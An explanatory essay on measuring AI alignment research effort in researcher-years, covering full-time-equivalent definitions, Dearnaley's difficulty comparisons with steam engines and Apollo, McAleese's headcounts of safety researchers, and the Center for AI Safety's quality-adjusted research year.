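# Counting alignment effort in researcher-years, and why the unit drifts

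## What a researcher-year is and how it is used to state difficulty

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than those people. Opinions on how hard the problem is differ enormously, even among people who have worked on it for years. Some of them estimate the effort it will take, usually in researcher-years. A researcher-year is the amount of work one person does in a year of full-time research. Two people working half time for a year supply one researcher-year, as do twelve people working full time for a month. An estimate that alignment will take another 100,000 researcher-years doesn't give a completion date, because that depends on how many people do the work.

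### Full-time equivalents, stock and flow

Many people do research for only part of their week, so government statisticians count researchers in full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time people make one. UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE*, a definition from the United Nations body for trade and development, defines FTE as the hours a person or group spends on research and development in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. A lecturer who spends 40% of her working hours on research therefore counts as one head and 0.4 FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for research statistics, defines FTE and headcount separately for this reason. It also separates researchers from technicians and supporting staff, a distinction that people tend to ignore without saying so when they estimate the size of alignment by comparing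 it with old engineering projects.

An FTE is a rate and a researcher-year is an amount, like a kilowatt and a kilowatt-hour. A field of 500 FTEs supplies 500 researcher-years each year. This yearly supply is the flow of effort, and the total supplied since the field began is the stock. Statements about how much work a problem needs refer to the stock.

In a growing field, the flow and the stock can grow at quite different rates. Roger Dearnaley (2026), in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, takes the alignment field to be growing at roughly 20% a year and asks what would happen if that rose to 50%. After five years at 50%, the flow would be about 7.6 times what it is now, but the stock would be only four times as large. A field that has long grown at 20% a year has accumulated about five and a half years of work at its present size. Five years of growth at 50% would add about sixteen more,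 for a total of about twenty-two. The stock grows less than the flow because most of the new recruits arrive near the end of the period and have had little time to work. Someone who measures progress by headcount would therefore think the field was nearly twice as far along as it is.

### Difficulty stated as an amount of effort

An effort-based difficulty estimate predicts how much work researchers will need to solve a problem, rather than when they will solve it. Few such estimates have been published for alignment, and the most developed one was based on a picture that had no numbers on it.

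Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted the picture on Twitter in 2023. Its horizontal axis runs from "Trivial" through "Steam Engine", "Apollo" and "P vs NP" to "Impossible", and the curves show how likely different camps think each level of difficulty is. P vs NP is the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. People at Anthropic and elsewhere still use these labels to describe how hard alignment might be. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that the difficulty could still lie in "the Apollo regime" and that little evidence so far rules this out. He was somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs NP, but thought it could come close.

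Readers disagree about whether those are claims about effort. Hubinger associates the steam-engine end of the range with a kind of problem in which developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. Michael Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, also reads the comparison as being about the kind of problem. His example is Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who spent four years building a steam-powered vehicle and finished it in 1769. It had no brakes, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Steam engineers could survive such mistakes and try again, but Dickens doubts that the builders of a superintelligent AI could. A commenter on Dickens's post noted that "as hard as the steam engine" can mean either that the safety problems are similar or that solving them takes the same total effort, however people spend it. The commenter took Olah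 to mean total effort, and suggested crudely relabelling the axis as a number of person-hours.

Dearnaley uses person-years, which suits the historical projects because they employed inspectors and engineers as well as researchers. He got most of his figures by asking language models for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from guessed factors.

| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
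| Steam-engine safety | about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | since 1971, unsolved | 3,000–6,000 so far; 6,000–60,000 in total |
| AI safety and alignment | since 2001, unsolved | 3,600–27,000 so far |

The alignment row is a stock measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), and it counts anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety as that fraction of a person. Its range is wide because the models' estimates disagreed. With web research, Anthropic's Claude Opus put the total at 4,500–12,000 in one attempt and 5,300–8,700 in another, while OpenAI's ChatGPT gave 9,000–23,000 and then 12,000–26,000. They differed mostly over how far to scale up an existing headcount of the field. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the difference, so he took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum from all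 his estimates, added some work on learning theory, and used the geometric mean of about 10,000 as his central figure.

Dearnaley then asks what state the older projects had reached after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety had taken 3,600 person-years by around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and most of thermodynamics but still had 75–88% of the labour ahead. It passed 10,000 person-years in the 1880s and was close to finished. Rocketry reached 3,600 around 1945, with the V-2, and 27,000 around 1954, when a Moon landing still looked decades off to most informed observers. Dearnaley thinks alignment is less advanced than steam safety was at equal effort but more advanced than rocketry was, so he places its total difficulty between the two. He separately guesses that the field is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the laborious, less conceptual part.

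He doesn't calculate a total, but if 10,000 person-years are a tenth of the job, the whole job is about 100,000. The ends of his range give 36,000 and 270,000. Both are more than steam-engine safety took and less than a tenth of what Apollo took, which fits the conclusion he states in words.

The estimate is not very reliable. Dearnaley says the 10% is a gut feeling, and the total depends directly on it. If only 5% of the work is done, the central figure doubles. The comparison with rocketry relies on investors now betting heavily on AI that people can both build and control, whereas nobody was making such a bet on Moon rockets in 1954. Investors' enthusiasm is weak evidence of how much of alignment anyone has solved. Some of the historical inputs are also shaky. The entry for boiler inspectors, the largest part of the steam-engine total, is 10,000–20,000 person-years and cites some 500–1,500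 inspectors over 45 years. Even 500 inspectors over 45 years would make 22,500 person-years, so the entry is consistent only if there were far fewer inspectors for much of the period. The exercise still has some value, because even an estimate that is off by a factor of three can distinguish a 100,000-year problem from a three-million-year one, and Dearnaley claims little more than that.

Olah placed P versus NP beyond Apollo, yet on these figures it needs about as much work as steam-engine safety and roughly a hundredth of what Apollo took. Dearnaley concludes that beyond Apollo the axis stops measuring effort and starts measuring how much a problem depends on a shift in basic ideas, which money and recruits cannot easily produce. People who place alignment at that end of the range would reject both his 10% and his total. They think most of the work so far may have been wasted, so 10,000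 accumulated person-years would be almost no guide to how much is left.

Difficulty can also be stated as a level on a scale. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks scenarios by the kind of technique that would suffice. Another measure is the "alignment tax", which is what developers give up to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Difficulty can also be stated in calendar time. If Anyone Builds It's *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, grants that humanity would probably manage with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Converting that statement into researcher-years requires assuming a headcount, because it doesn't give one.

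### From effort to a date

Going the other way, from researcher-years to a date, takes a formula. Let L(t) be the number of full-time-equivalent researchers at work in year t. Let q(t) be what one researcher-year in year t is worth, measured against a researcher-year in some chosen base year, so that q equals 1 in the base year. Let N be the difficulty of the problem in base-year researcher-years. Researchers then solve the problem in the first year T for which

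L(1)·q(1) + L(2)·q(2) + … + L(T)·q(T) ≥ N.

T is the number of years it takes for the field's work to add up to N, where each year's work is the number of researchers, L, multiplied by the worth of a researcher-year, q. The count starts when the field started if N is the whole difficulty, or now if N is only what remains. If L is constant and q stays at 1, T is N divided by L.

Most people who state difficulty in researcher-years leave out q, which is the same as setting it to 1 every year. The unit can be used this way only if it has three properties.

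The formula requires years from different people to be exchangeable, because its single L does not distinguish between researchers. Dearnaley's steam-engine total counts a year of Lord Kelvin's work on thermodynamics the same as a year of checking boilers in Hartford. In his rocketry total, the pioneers up to 1945, including Tsiolkovsky and Goddard, account for some 250–350 of about three and a half million person-years, or less than one part in ten thousand. This is a fair record of labour, but it is a guide to what a problem needs only if one kind of year can stand in for another. Years of checking boilers could not have replaced years of mathematical research on P versus NP, for example.

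Researcher-years must also be additive. A thousand people working for one year should make as much progress as a hundred people working for ten, and a second thousand researcher-years should add the same amount of progress whether they come after the first thousand or alongside them. The formula simply adds researcher-years together, so the value of each year does not depend on how many people are working at once.

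Finally, a researcher-year must keep its value over time, so that a year of work in 2035 advances the problem as much as a year of work in 2025 did. The unit drifts when the amount of progress made per researcher-year changes, which the formula represents as q(t) moving away from 1. Better tools raise q, and running out of easy ideas lowers it. If we knew how q would change, we could correct for it and leave N as it is. Otherwise, the same N is compatible with very different dates for solving the problem.

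In a comment on Dearnaley's post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a reader objected that a person-year of research in the 2020s achieves more than one in the 1900s, let alone the 1800s, because results spread faster, tools are stronger, and researchers can run and repeat alignment experiments with small resources. Dearnaley agreed that the two are almost certainly not equivalent, but replied that his guess of 10% already allows for the difference because it rests overwhelmingly on progress in the last five years or so.

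The reply is right that judging progress by recent work expresses the remaining difficulty in something close to present-day researcher-years. Older work distorts the estimate little, since a field growing at 20% a year has done about 60% of all its work in the latest five years. But the comparison with steam engines and Apollo still treats a modern year as equal to a Victorian one. If a modern year is worth three Victorian ones, then 10,000 person-years of alignment work correspond to 30,000 of steam-engine work, and the point of comparison moves from the 1880s to the end of the steam-engine work. A guess fitted to the last five years also doesn't cover the next ten, when q may change again.

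People have defined alignment effort in several ways in order to count it. The simplest is to add up full-time researchers and give each the same weight. Some writers instead weight each researcher's year by its quality relative to a stated reference researcher. Others treat research effort as a combination of people and the computing power they use. Some also try to convert the work of AI agents into the number of human researcher-years it would replace. For example, in an interview quoted in *Could we automate AI alignment research?*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, spoke of automated researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week".

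## Counting full-time researchers

Giving every full-time researcher the same weight means estimating L in the formula above and leaving q at 1. A new recruit then counts as much as someone who founded a research area, and the thousandth researcher adds as much as the tenth.

The best argument for counting this way is that other people can check the result. The count is a list of organizations with a number beside each, and anyone who works at one of them can point out if its number is wrong. Nobody has to judge whose research is good, which is useful in a field where some people think most of the work so far may have been wasted. People who disagree about whether interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model) is essential or useless can still agree on how many people work on it.

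Governments count researchers the same way. Eurostat (2026), the statistical office of the European Union, takes its definitions from the Frascati Manual, and since 2003 EU law has required member states to report their research staff in FTE every year.

### What official statisticians count

The OECD defines headcount as the number of individuals who contribute to an organization's own research and development in a given period, usually a calendar year. It asks for this figure alongside full-time equivalents (FTE) because counting only people whose main job is research would understate the effort, while counting everyone who does any research would overstate it.

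The OECD treats full-time equivalents (FTE) as the main figure for international comparisons. Adding up headcounts across organizations counts a person with two employers twice, so the total is closer to a number of jobs than of people. One person can contribute at most one FTE a year, however many employers they have or hours they work. The OECD also advises statisticians to review anyone who spends less than a tenth of the working year on research, since many tiny contributions can inflate the totals.

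The Frascati Manual defines researchers as professionals engaged in the "conception or creation of new knowledge", and it classifies people by the tasks they perform rather than by job title, degree or seniority. A technician who does a researcher's work on a project counts as a researcher for that project. Managers who plan the scientific side of the work also count, as do doctoral students engaged in research. People who write programs or run experiments under a researcher's supervision are usually classed as technicians.

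Counts of the alignment field are looser than this. The most detailed are Stephen McAleese's two counts, in which "researcher" means a research scientist, research engineer or research analyst.

### McAleese's two counts

In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 300 FTEs were doing technical AI safety research and another 100 were doing non-technical work such as policy and governance. When he repeated the estimate in September 2025, his technical list had 70 organizations, 68 of them still active, with 620 FTEs between them. The non-technical count had grown to about 500, for a total of roughly 1,100.

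He found the organizations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited each organization's website. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work to make what he called an intuitive guess at staff numbers. The big AI companies were the hardest to estimate, and for them he relied partly on their research agendas and publications. He put Anthropic at 40, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

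Readers also noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, was listed twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. One reader wondered whether one row was for core staff and the other for hackathon volunteers, but McAleese said it was a mistake and promised to delete the duplicate. His revised list has 67 active organizations and 604 FTEs. Deleting the duplicate would have lowered the total by either 10 or 40 FTEs, so he must have changed other rows as well.

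Here an outsider spotted the fault and the author fixed it, which is how the count's defenders say it should work. Some disputes were harder to settle. In 2022 a reader went through the non-technical list and argued that its total of 93 should be about 55, because several of the institutes employed only a few people who worked on AI safety. McAleese removed two organizations that had no full-time researchers and cut some of the other entries, but his final estimate was still about 100. Both could see the same staff pages, but they disagreed about who on them was working on safety.

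McAleese also fitted exponential curves to his 2025 data, which gave annual growth rates of 24% for technical organizations and 21% for technical FTEs. The model he had fitted in 2022 predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 22% below the 620 he found. The two datasets treat the past differently, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean the field grew faster than expected.

### How the past staff numbers affect the growth rate

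McAleese's 2025 model assigns each organization's current staff to every year since it was founded, so it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. McAleese acknowledged the problem after a reader who had been around in 2015 said that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research that year, compared with about 50 in the model. In 2022 he had assumed that each organization started small and grew linearly to its current size.

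The difference is large enough to affect any estimate in researcher-years. The table below applies both assumptions to the organizations in the unrevised 2025 list. The straight-line column starts each organization with one person and adds staff in equal steps until 2025 or the year it closed, except that organizations founded in 2025 start with their full staff. Both columns end at 624, the sum of the published rows, which is four more than McAleese's stated total.

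| | Current staff in every year | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| FTEs in 2010 | 50 | 9 |
| FTEs in 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| FTEs in 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| FTEs in 2022 | 406 | 159 |
| FTEs in 2025 | 624 | 624 |
| Fitted growth per year | 21% | 30% |
| Researcher-years, 2010–2025 | about 3,400 | about 1,900 |

The first column reproduces McAleese's 21%. Assuming straight-line growth for the same organizations gives about 30% a year and lowers the 2015 figure to 25, which agrees with the reader's memory. The true figure for 2022 is probably between the columns. McAleese's count that year included a little over 200 people at organizations he could name, but he had missed some organizations that already existed.

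Assigning current staff to every year means that existing organizations never grow in the estimate. The total rises only when someone founds a new one, so the 21% is a rate of founding, weighted by size. This may also explain part of the flattening that another reader noticed at the end of the curve. McAleese reasonably attributed it to the year not being over, but the method would miss hiring at older organizations in every year.

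One reader compared the 21% with growth of perhaps 30–40% a year in AI capabilities research and suggested that alignment was growing more slowly. Most of that gap disappears under the straight-line assumption. The capabilities figure was also rough, since it was based on the growth of a few companies' total staff and the number of machine-learning papers.

The choice also changes the estimate of how long the remaining work will take. Suppose the technical field has done a tenth of the work, which is close to Dearnaley's guess for alignment as a whole. The remaining nine tenths would then take nine times the effort so far. If the field stayed at its 2025 size, it would need about 49 more years if the effort so far is 3,400 researcher-years, and about 28 if it is 1,900.

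The answer in years changes if the counting error is larger in some years than in others, or if the definition of the field widens over time. If McAleese had missed half the researchers in every year, however, correcting the count would double both the past effort and the present workforce, and the answer would stay the same.

### Who is missing from the list

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley, objected that McAleese had really counted the people who work at AI safety organizations. The researcher knew of a good deal of technical safety work done in universities by people who never call it that, some of whom work on little else. The count also includes staff of safety organizations who do other things, but the researcher expected the omissions to outweigh them. Chinese groups were notably absent. The table listed 10 FTEs for the researcher's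 own center, which the researcher estimated had about 18.

McAleese agreed with the main point. He said he was using employment at these organizations as a proxy for the size of the field, and that he might add an "other" category for people outside them. He also said he had tried to find as many groups as he could, and invited readers to name any that were missing. The published technical table lists one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

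That missing category makes the 2022 and 2025 figures hard to compare. The 300 technical researchers in 2022 included about 80 independent researchers, academics elsewhere and people in training schemes, whom McAleese had found by going through authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The 2025 table has no such row, though it lists two individual researchers and a training scheme separately. The field doubled in three years on the headline figures, or nearly tripled if the 80 are left out of the 2022 count. But some of that increase comes from organizations that already existed in 2022 and that McAleese found only later.

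Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept going up. If each new count adds people who had already been working for years, the present count is probably missing people too. The reader inferred from the size of past revisions that it was too low by 50–100%, which would put the technical field at about 900–1,200 FTEs. McAleese replied that he had added organizations but had also changed his assumption about past staffing, which raises the early figures even if he finds no new people. The reader's inference is therefore too strong, although it is plausible that the present count is too low.

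Conference papers provide some evidence about the people not on the list. In 2026, researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers that three major machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. It classified 2,328 as AI safety papers. The yearly number rose fifteenfold, from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, while McAleese's technical count doubled.

The researchers also checked the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments against a list of known safety organizations and funders. They found a connection for five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and for 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could retrieve, or about 16%. They estimate they missed roughly a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to explain all the papers without a connection. Most safety papers at these conferences now come from people whom a list of safety organizations would probably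 leave out.

Those papers are good evidence that the organizational count leaves people out, but poor evidence of how many people or researcher-years it misses. Some authors probably spent only a few weeks on a safety question before returning to other work, and the model was given only each paper's title and abstract. Conferences also miss much of the field. The model found only nine papers on AI control, which aims to stop a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned, though McAleese's list includes organizations devoted to it.

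No comparably detailed count seems to exist for 2026. A review of hiring in the field from that spring found no reliable estimate of the workforce, but forecast that 2,000–2,500 people would complete research fellowships in AI safety during the year. If these fellowships last three months on average, the fellows will supply some 500–600 researcher-years, nearly as much as McAleese's entire revised technical list. The OECD would count paid doctoral students in proportion to the time they spend on research, and there seems little reason to treat paid fellows differently.

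### Where alignment research ends

With a complete list of AI researchers, anyone counting would still have to decide which ones work on alignment. That has become harder as companies have made alignment methods part of ordinary model training.

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, includes three such methods in its list of technical safety work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that rate well. In constitutional AI, the model revises its own outputs to fit a written set of rules, and developers then train it on the revisions. In deliberative alignment, developers teach a model to reason explicitly about their safety policies when it answers. As 80,000 Hours notes, developers use human feedback to fine-tune most leading models, Anthropic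 has used constitutional AI to train Claude, and OpenAI has used deliberative alignment for its o-series models.

An engineer who improves one of these methods so that a chatbot follows instructions better could be doing alignment research or product development. The OECD's rule of looking at tasks doesn't help, because the tasks may be identical. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety by its purpose, as work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, so two people could run the same experiment and only one would count. By 2025 he was including teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that this count would leave out, for example, a language-model researcher who divides her time between testing models on benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. An official statistician would record her alignment work as a fraction of an FTE.

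These choices matter most at the large companies. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so McAleese's 15 FTEs are 0.5% of its staff. If a broader definition included 5% of staff, OpenAI alone would have 150 FTEs, and his revised total would rise by more than a fifth.

A stricter definition would lower the count. McAleese's technical list includes 100 FTEs at three organizations that mainly evaluate models for dangerous abilities or behaviour: the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. It also includes companies that work on AI security, and McAleese confirmed that it covers misuse of AI as well as misalignment. Evaluations can reveal that a model is unsafe, but someone estimating the effort needed to make models safe might reasonably exclude most of this work. The non-technical list is broader still. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which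 McAleese had put at 25 FTEs, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

80,000 Hours suspects that the figure of 1,100 is too low because it covers only organizations that call their work AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major risks from AI, not all of them on the risk that AI systems will seek power. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published in February 2026, repeats the estimate, but neither article explains how 80,000 Hours arrived at it. The omissions from McAleese's list make the estimate plausible, but it has no itemized list that readers could correct, and it covers more than alignment.

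80,000 Hours uses the figure to argue that the field is small, comparing it with the 3,000–4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. An error of a factor of two hardly matters for that argument, but it matters much more when estimating a growth rate. 80,000 Hours had estimated about 300 people in 2022. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the count has grown tenfold since then, but an unknown part of that growth comes from including people the earlier estimate would have left out.

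## Weighting researchers by the quality of their work

Publication records suggest that researchers differ widely in how much they achieve, which would make a headcount a poor measure of effort. In *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016) matched about 200,000 publications to 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada. A fifth of the professors had written roughly half the papers, so the average professor in that fifth had published about four times as much as the average professor in the rest.

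Output is even more concentrated in some other groups. Kwiek (2015), in *The European research elite*, studied 17,211 academics in 11 countries and found that the most productive tenth produced almost half of all output. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, cite their earlier finding that a tenth of Polish scientists produced about half of the country's research over three decades, and that the top 1% produced about a tenth of it. At Norwegian universities in the 1980s, the less productive half of the tenured staff produced only about 15% of publications.

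If output in alignment were distributed as it is in Polish science, about 60 of the 604 technical researchers on McAleese's revised list would produce as much as the other 544 combined. With the distribution found in Norwegian universities, hiring another 300 people like those in the bottom half would raise the headcount by 50% and the amount of research by about 15%.

Unequal output among researchers doesn't by itself make a headcount wrong, though. If new recruits have the same mix of productivity as existing researchers, doubling the headcount doubles the sum of their individual outputs, however unequal those are. The count goes wrong when the mix changes, or when someone compares groups with different mixes, such as a company that hires only proven researchers and a fellowship for beginners.

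### How far the inequality carries over to alignment

Publication counts exaggerate some of the differences between researchers. A professor who signs her students' papers gets credit for work they did, and a famous professor can attract more students. More broadly, early success brings money and recognition that make later success more likely, a pattern sociologists call cumulative advantage. Kwiek and Roszka followed 144,314 Polish scientists and found that the most productive tenth differed from the rest almost entirely in how much they published in the most prestigious journals. They think access to those journals helps an existing elite reproduce itself. A weight based on such data would partly measure researchers' resources, and a top researcher who moved to a new organization might leave many of those behind.

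Inequality in publishing also changes over time. Way and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone publishes the same amount and close to 1 when one person publishes nearly everything. The coefficient fell from 0.62 in the 1970s to 0.40 in the 2000s. They suggest that less productive professors may have caught up, or that departments may have become more selective.

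It is also much easier to see who did well in the past than to predict who will. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) drew on an informal review of research into how far people predictably differ, and concluded that the differences can matter a great deal but that people often oversell them. Hindsight can help in weighting past alignment work, but a forecast of the next ten years has to weight people before they have done their best work, and some of them may never do good work.

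There is little direct evidence about how much alignment researchers differ in the quality of their work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined co-authorship in AI safety and ethics and found that only 4,564 authors, about 22% of the total, had contributed to more than one paper in the collection. Many of the others had probably just started or mainly worked on something else, so the figure probably overstates the inequality among researchers. An FTE count already gives little weight to people who work on safety only occasionally, so a low quality weight would penalize them twice. Nobody seems to have measured how much full-time alignment researchers differ from one another.

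### The quality-adjusted research year

The most detailed attempt at weighting came from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, in July 2023. The Center needed a unit for comparing what programmes that draw people into safety research achieved. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one of three posts about the Center's model, uses the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY.

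One QARY is 2,000 hours of research (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a reference researcher. The reference researcher is a research scientist of average ability in the machine-learning research community, working at the peak of their career. They study adversarial robustness, making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. They do the work now rather than later, and they stay in AI.

Everyone else's work is scaled up or down from there. For one participant in a programme, the formula is

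QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt.

The integral covers the 60 years after the programme starts. Scientist-equivalence is how many hours of a research scientist's work the Center would accept in exchange for one hour from another type of researcher. It is 10 for professors and 0.1 for both engineers and PhD students. Relevance weights topics in the same way. Work on trojans, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off in a model, has a relevance of 10, while research with little bearing on safety gets 0. The time discount makes research a year from now worth 20% less than research today.

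The Center illustrates the formula with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a professional research scientist, which gives a scientist-equivalence of 0.02. Each has an ability of 1. They start research in two years and continue until year 60, with no discounting, no loss of productivity and no departures, so the integral comes to 58 years. Because of the programme, they work on adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1, instead of a topic with a relevance of 0. Each student then supplies 0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs that would not otherwise have existed. Ten students supply 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

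For real programmes, the Center added the other factors one group at a time. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for high-school students, and MLSS was a summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates. The other two rows cover a student group at a top university and a set of research stipends.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs from number of participants | After career prospects and researcher type | After ability and relevance | After productivity, departures and discounting |
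|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 130 | 350 | 3,100 | 43 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 64 | 90 | 340 | 6.4 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 180 | 170 | 980 | 50 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 28 | 130 | 900 | 17 |

The final step divides the stipends' total by more than fifty and the student group's by about twenty. Yet the four programmes rank in the same order per dollar in every column, with the stipends at the top and the Atlas Fellowship at the bottom. A funder choosing between them would have reached the same ranking without most of the weights. The weights matter more for estimating how many QARYs alignment will take, because that requires the absolute numbers, which they change greatly.

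The time discount causes a problem for difficulty estimates. With a discount of 20% a year, a researcher who never retired would supply only five QARYs in total, if all the other weights were 1. A field of constant size could supply at most five times its present yearly effort, so any problem that needed ten times that yearly effort would be unsolvable by definition.

The Center applies the discount because early work attracts people to a topic. It thinks interpretability might have 20% more researchers today if the field had started a year earlier. A difficulty estimate already includes those extra researchers in the headcount for later years, so giving early work a bonus for attracting them would count the same benefit twice. The discount is reasonable for deciding whom to fund, but not for adding up the effort a problem needs.

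### Objections to the weights

For comparison, the Center estimated what it would get by funding a talented person directly. Paying a scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for one year came to 84 QARYs. Paying a PhD student $250,000 to do so for five years came to 8.7.

One reader doubted that funding a scientist or a PhD student "for even 5 years" could be equivalent to 87 or 8 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), respectively. The reader had slightly misremembered the numbers, but the actual claim is stranger because the scientist supplies 84 QARYs in a single year. Another reader worked out that most of this comes from assuming that the scientist has ten times the average ability and does research ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which multiply to 100.

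One of the model's authors replied that this was broadly correct. Discounting over the year and slightly below-peak productivity reduce 100 to 84. The student also starts from 100, but the author multiplied that by about 0.5 for inexperience, 0.1 for being a PhD student, 5 for the number of years and 0.5 for discounting. The result is 12.5, which the author said falls to 8.4 with more exact inputs.

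A factor of ten in the Center's figure of 84 QARYs comes from its opinion that trojans are a more useful topic than adversarial robustness, not from the scientist's ability. Someone who thought the two topics equally useful would give the same scientist 8.4 QARYs.

A reader also asked where the tenfold ability entered the calculation, having found every ability parameter in the published code set to one. The average ability the code printed was also one. The question seems to have gone unanswered. The factor may be somewhere else in the code, but this is much harder to check than a duplicated row in a list of organizations.

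The weight for PhD students has a different weakness. Someone defended valuing a scientist at ten times a new PhD graduate by replying that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. But scientists have had longer to collect citations, and scientist-equivalence is supposed to compare an hour of one person's work with an hour of another's.

The Center got an even odder result when it analysed programmes for working researchers. It estimated that a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, produced 150 QARYs, nearly twice as many as the $500,000 scientist. The Center had assumed that attending would shift people's research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. One reader went through the code, found that this came to about half a QARY per attendee, and was surprised that a social could achieve so much.

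Another reader asked where such numbers came from. An author explained that the Center had asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, and had then judged for itself how relevant that work was. The reader replied that this might help the Center turn its intuitions into decisions, but was of little use to people who didn't know why it had those intuitions.

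The Center's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* warns that most of its assumptions came second-hand after "a short moment of thought", and that two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's result a thousandfold. That is more than the difference in labour between Apollo and steam-engine safety in Dearnaley's table, where Apollo took 100 to 250 times as much. Someone who thinks most alignment research so far has been wasted can give it a relevance of zero, and the total then depends on a disagreement that a headcount avoids.

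### A calculator for one career

A simpler set of weights appeared in 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was considering a career in AI safety built a calculator to estimate its value. It counts each year of research as 0.30 of the field's average in the first two years, 0.70 in the third and fourth, and 0.80 after that. The student expected to graduate in May 2029 and assumed that the career would end around 2033, when artificial general intelligence arrived. That leaves 3.6 years of work, or about 1.7 adjusted years (2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70). The student estimated the field's total at roughly 15,000 adjusted years.

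The 0.30 comes from the Norwegian publication counts. If the bottom half of researchers produce 15% of the output, they produce, on average, 30% as much as the average researcher. The student assumed that beginners belong to that half. The 0.70 is roughly where the student placed the boundary between the two halves. The post does not derive the 0.80 separately.

But the Norwegian data cover tenured staff, not beginners. They show how much colleagues differ, but they don't show how one person improves with experience. Way and colleagues studied careers and found that computer science professors' output rises on average for about five years after they are hired, then falls slowly and levels off. Only about a fifth of professors clearly followed the conventional pattern of a rapid rise and gradual decline.

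The weights are also inconsistent when applied to everyone. They are meant to be fractions of the field's average, so they should average 1, but if every researcher followed this path, nobody would rise above 0.80. The low numbers make sense for the student's purpose, which was a deliberately modest estimate for one person.

The post doesn't explain the 15,000 figure, but it cites McAleese's headcount and his 21% growth rate. If the whole field had always grown at that rate, it would have accumulated about 6,300 researcher-years by the end of 2025 and would pass 15,000 around 2030. The figure is therefore plausible as a projected total of unweighted researcher-years. Applying the student's weights to everyone in that total would reduce it to below 12,000.

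The student later added a warning to the post. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety had pointed out that the calculator listed the group's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe as 0.75%, when its 2022 estimate was 25%, and cited a January 2026 forecast by the group that didn't exist. The student, who had used a language model extensively for calculations and sources, said other numbers were probably wrong too. The member thought most of the remaining inputs looked about right, but had not checked all the sources.

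One commenter believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialize. If so, some researcher-years should have a negative weight, which neither set of weights allows. Counting them as positive makes the field look further along when they have set it back.

### Pay as a weight

Salaries might seem a better guide to the quality of a researcher's work than anyone's opinion, because employers lose money if they overpay. Salaries are also available for engineers and managers, who may publish little. Economists make a similar assumption about pay when they estimate research effort by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage.

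Some evidence from universities supports the idea. According to *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024), highly productive academics in ten European systems are overrepresented among the top earners and tend to earn more than less productive colleagues of the same seniority. This shows that pay and output are correlated, but not that someone paid twice as much produces twice as much.

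In one case, weighting researchers by pay gives a ratio fairly close to the Center's, given how rough both are. The Center priced its scientist at $500,000 a year and its PhD student at $50,000, a ratio of ten to one. Before discounting, its weights made a year of the scientist's work worth about twenty years of the student's.

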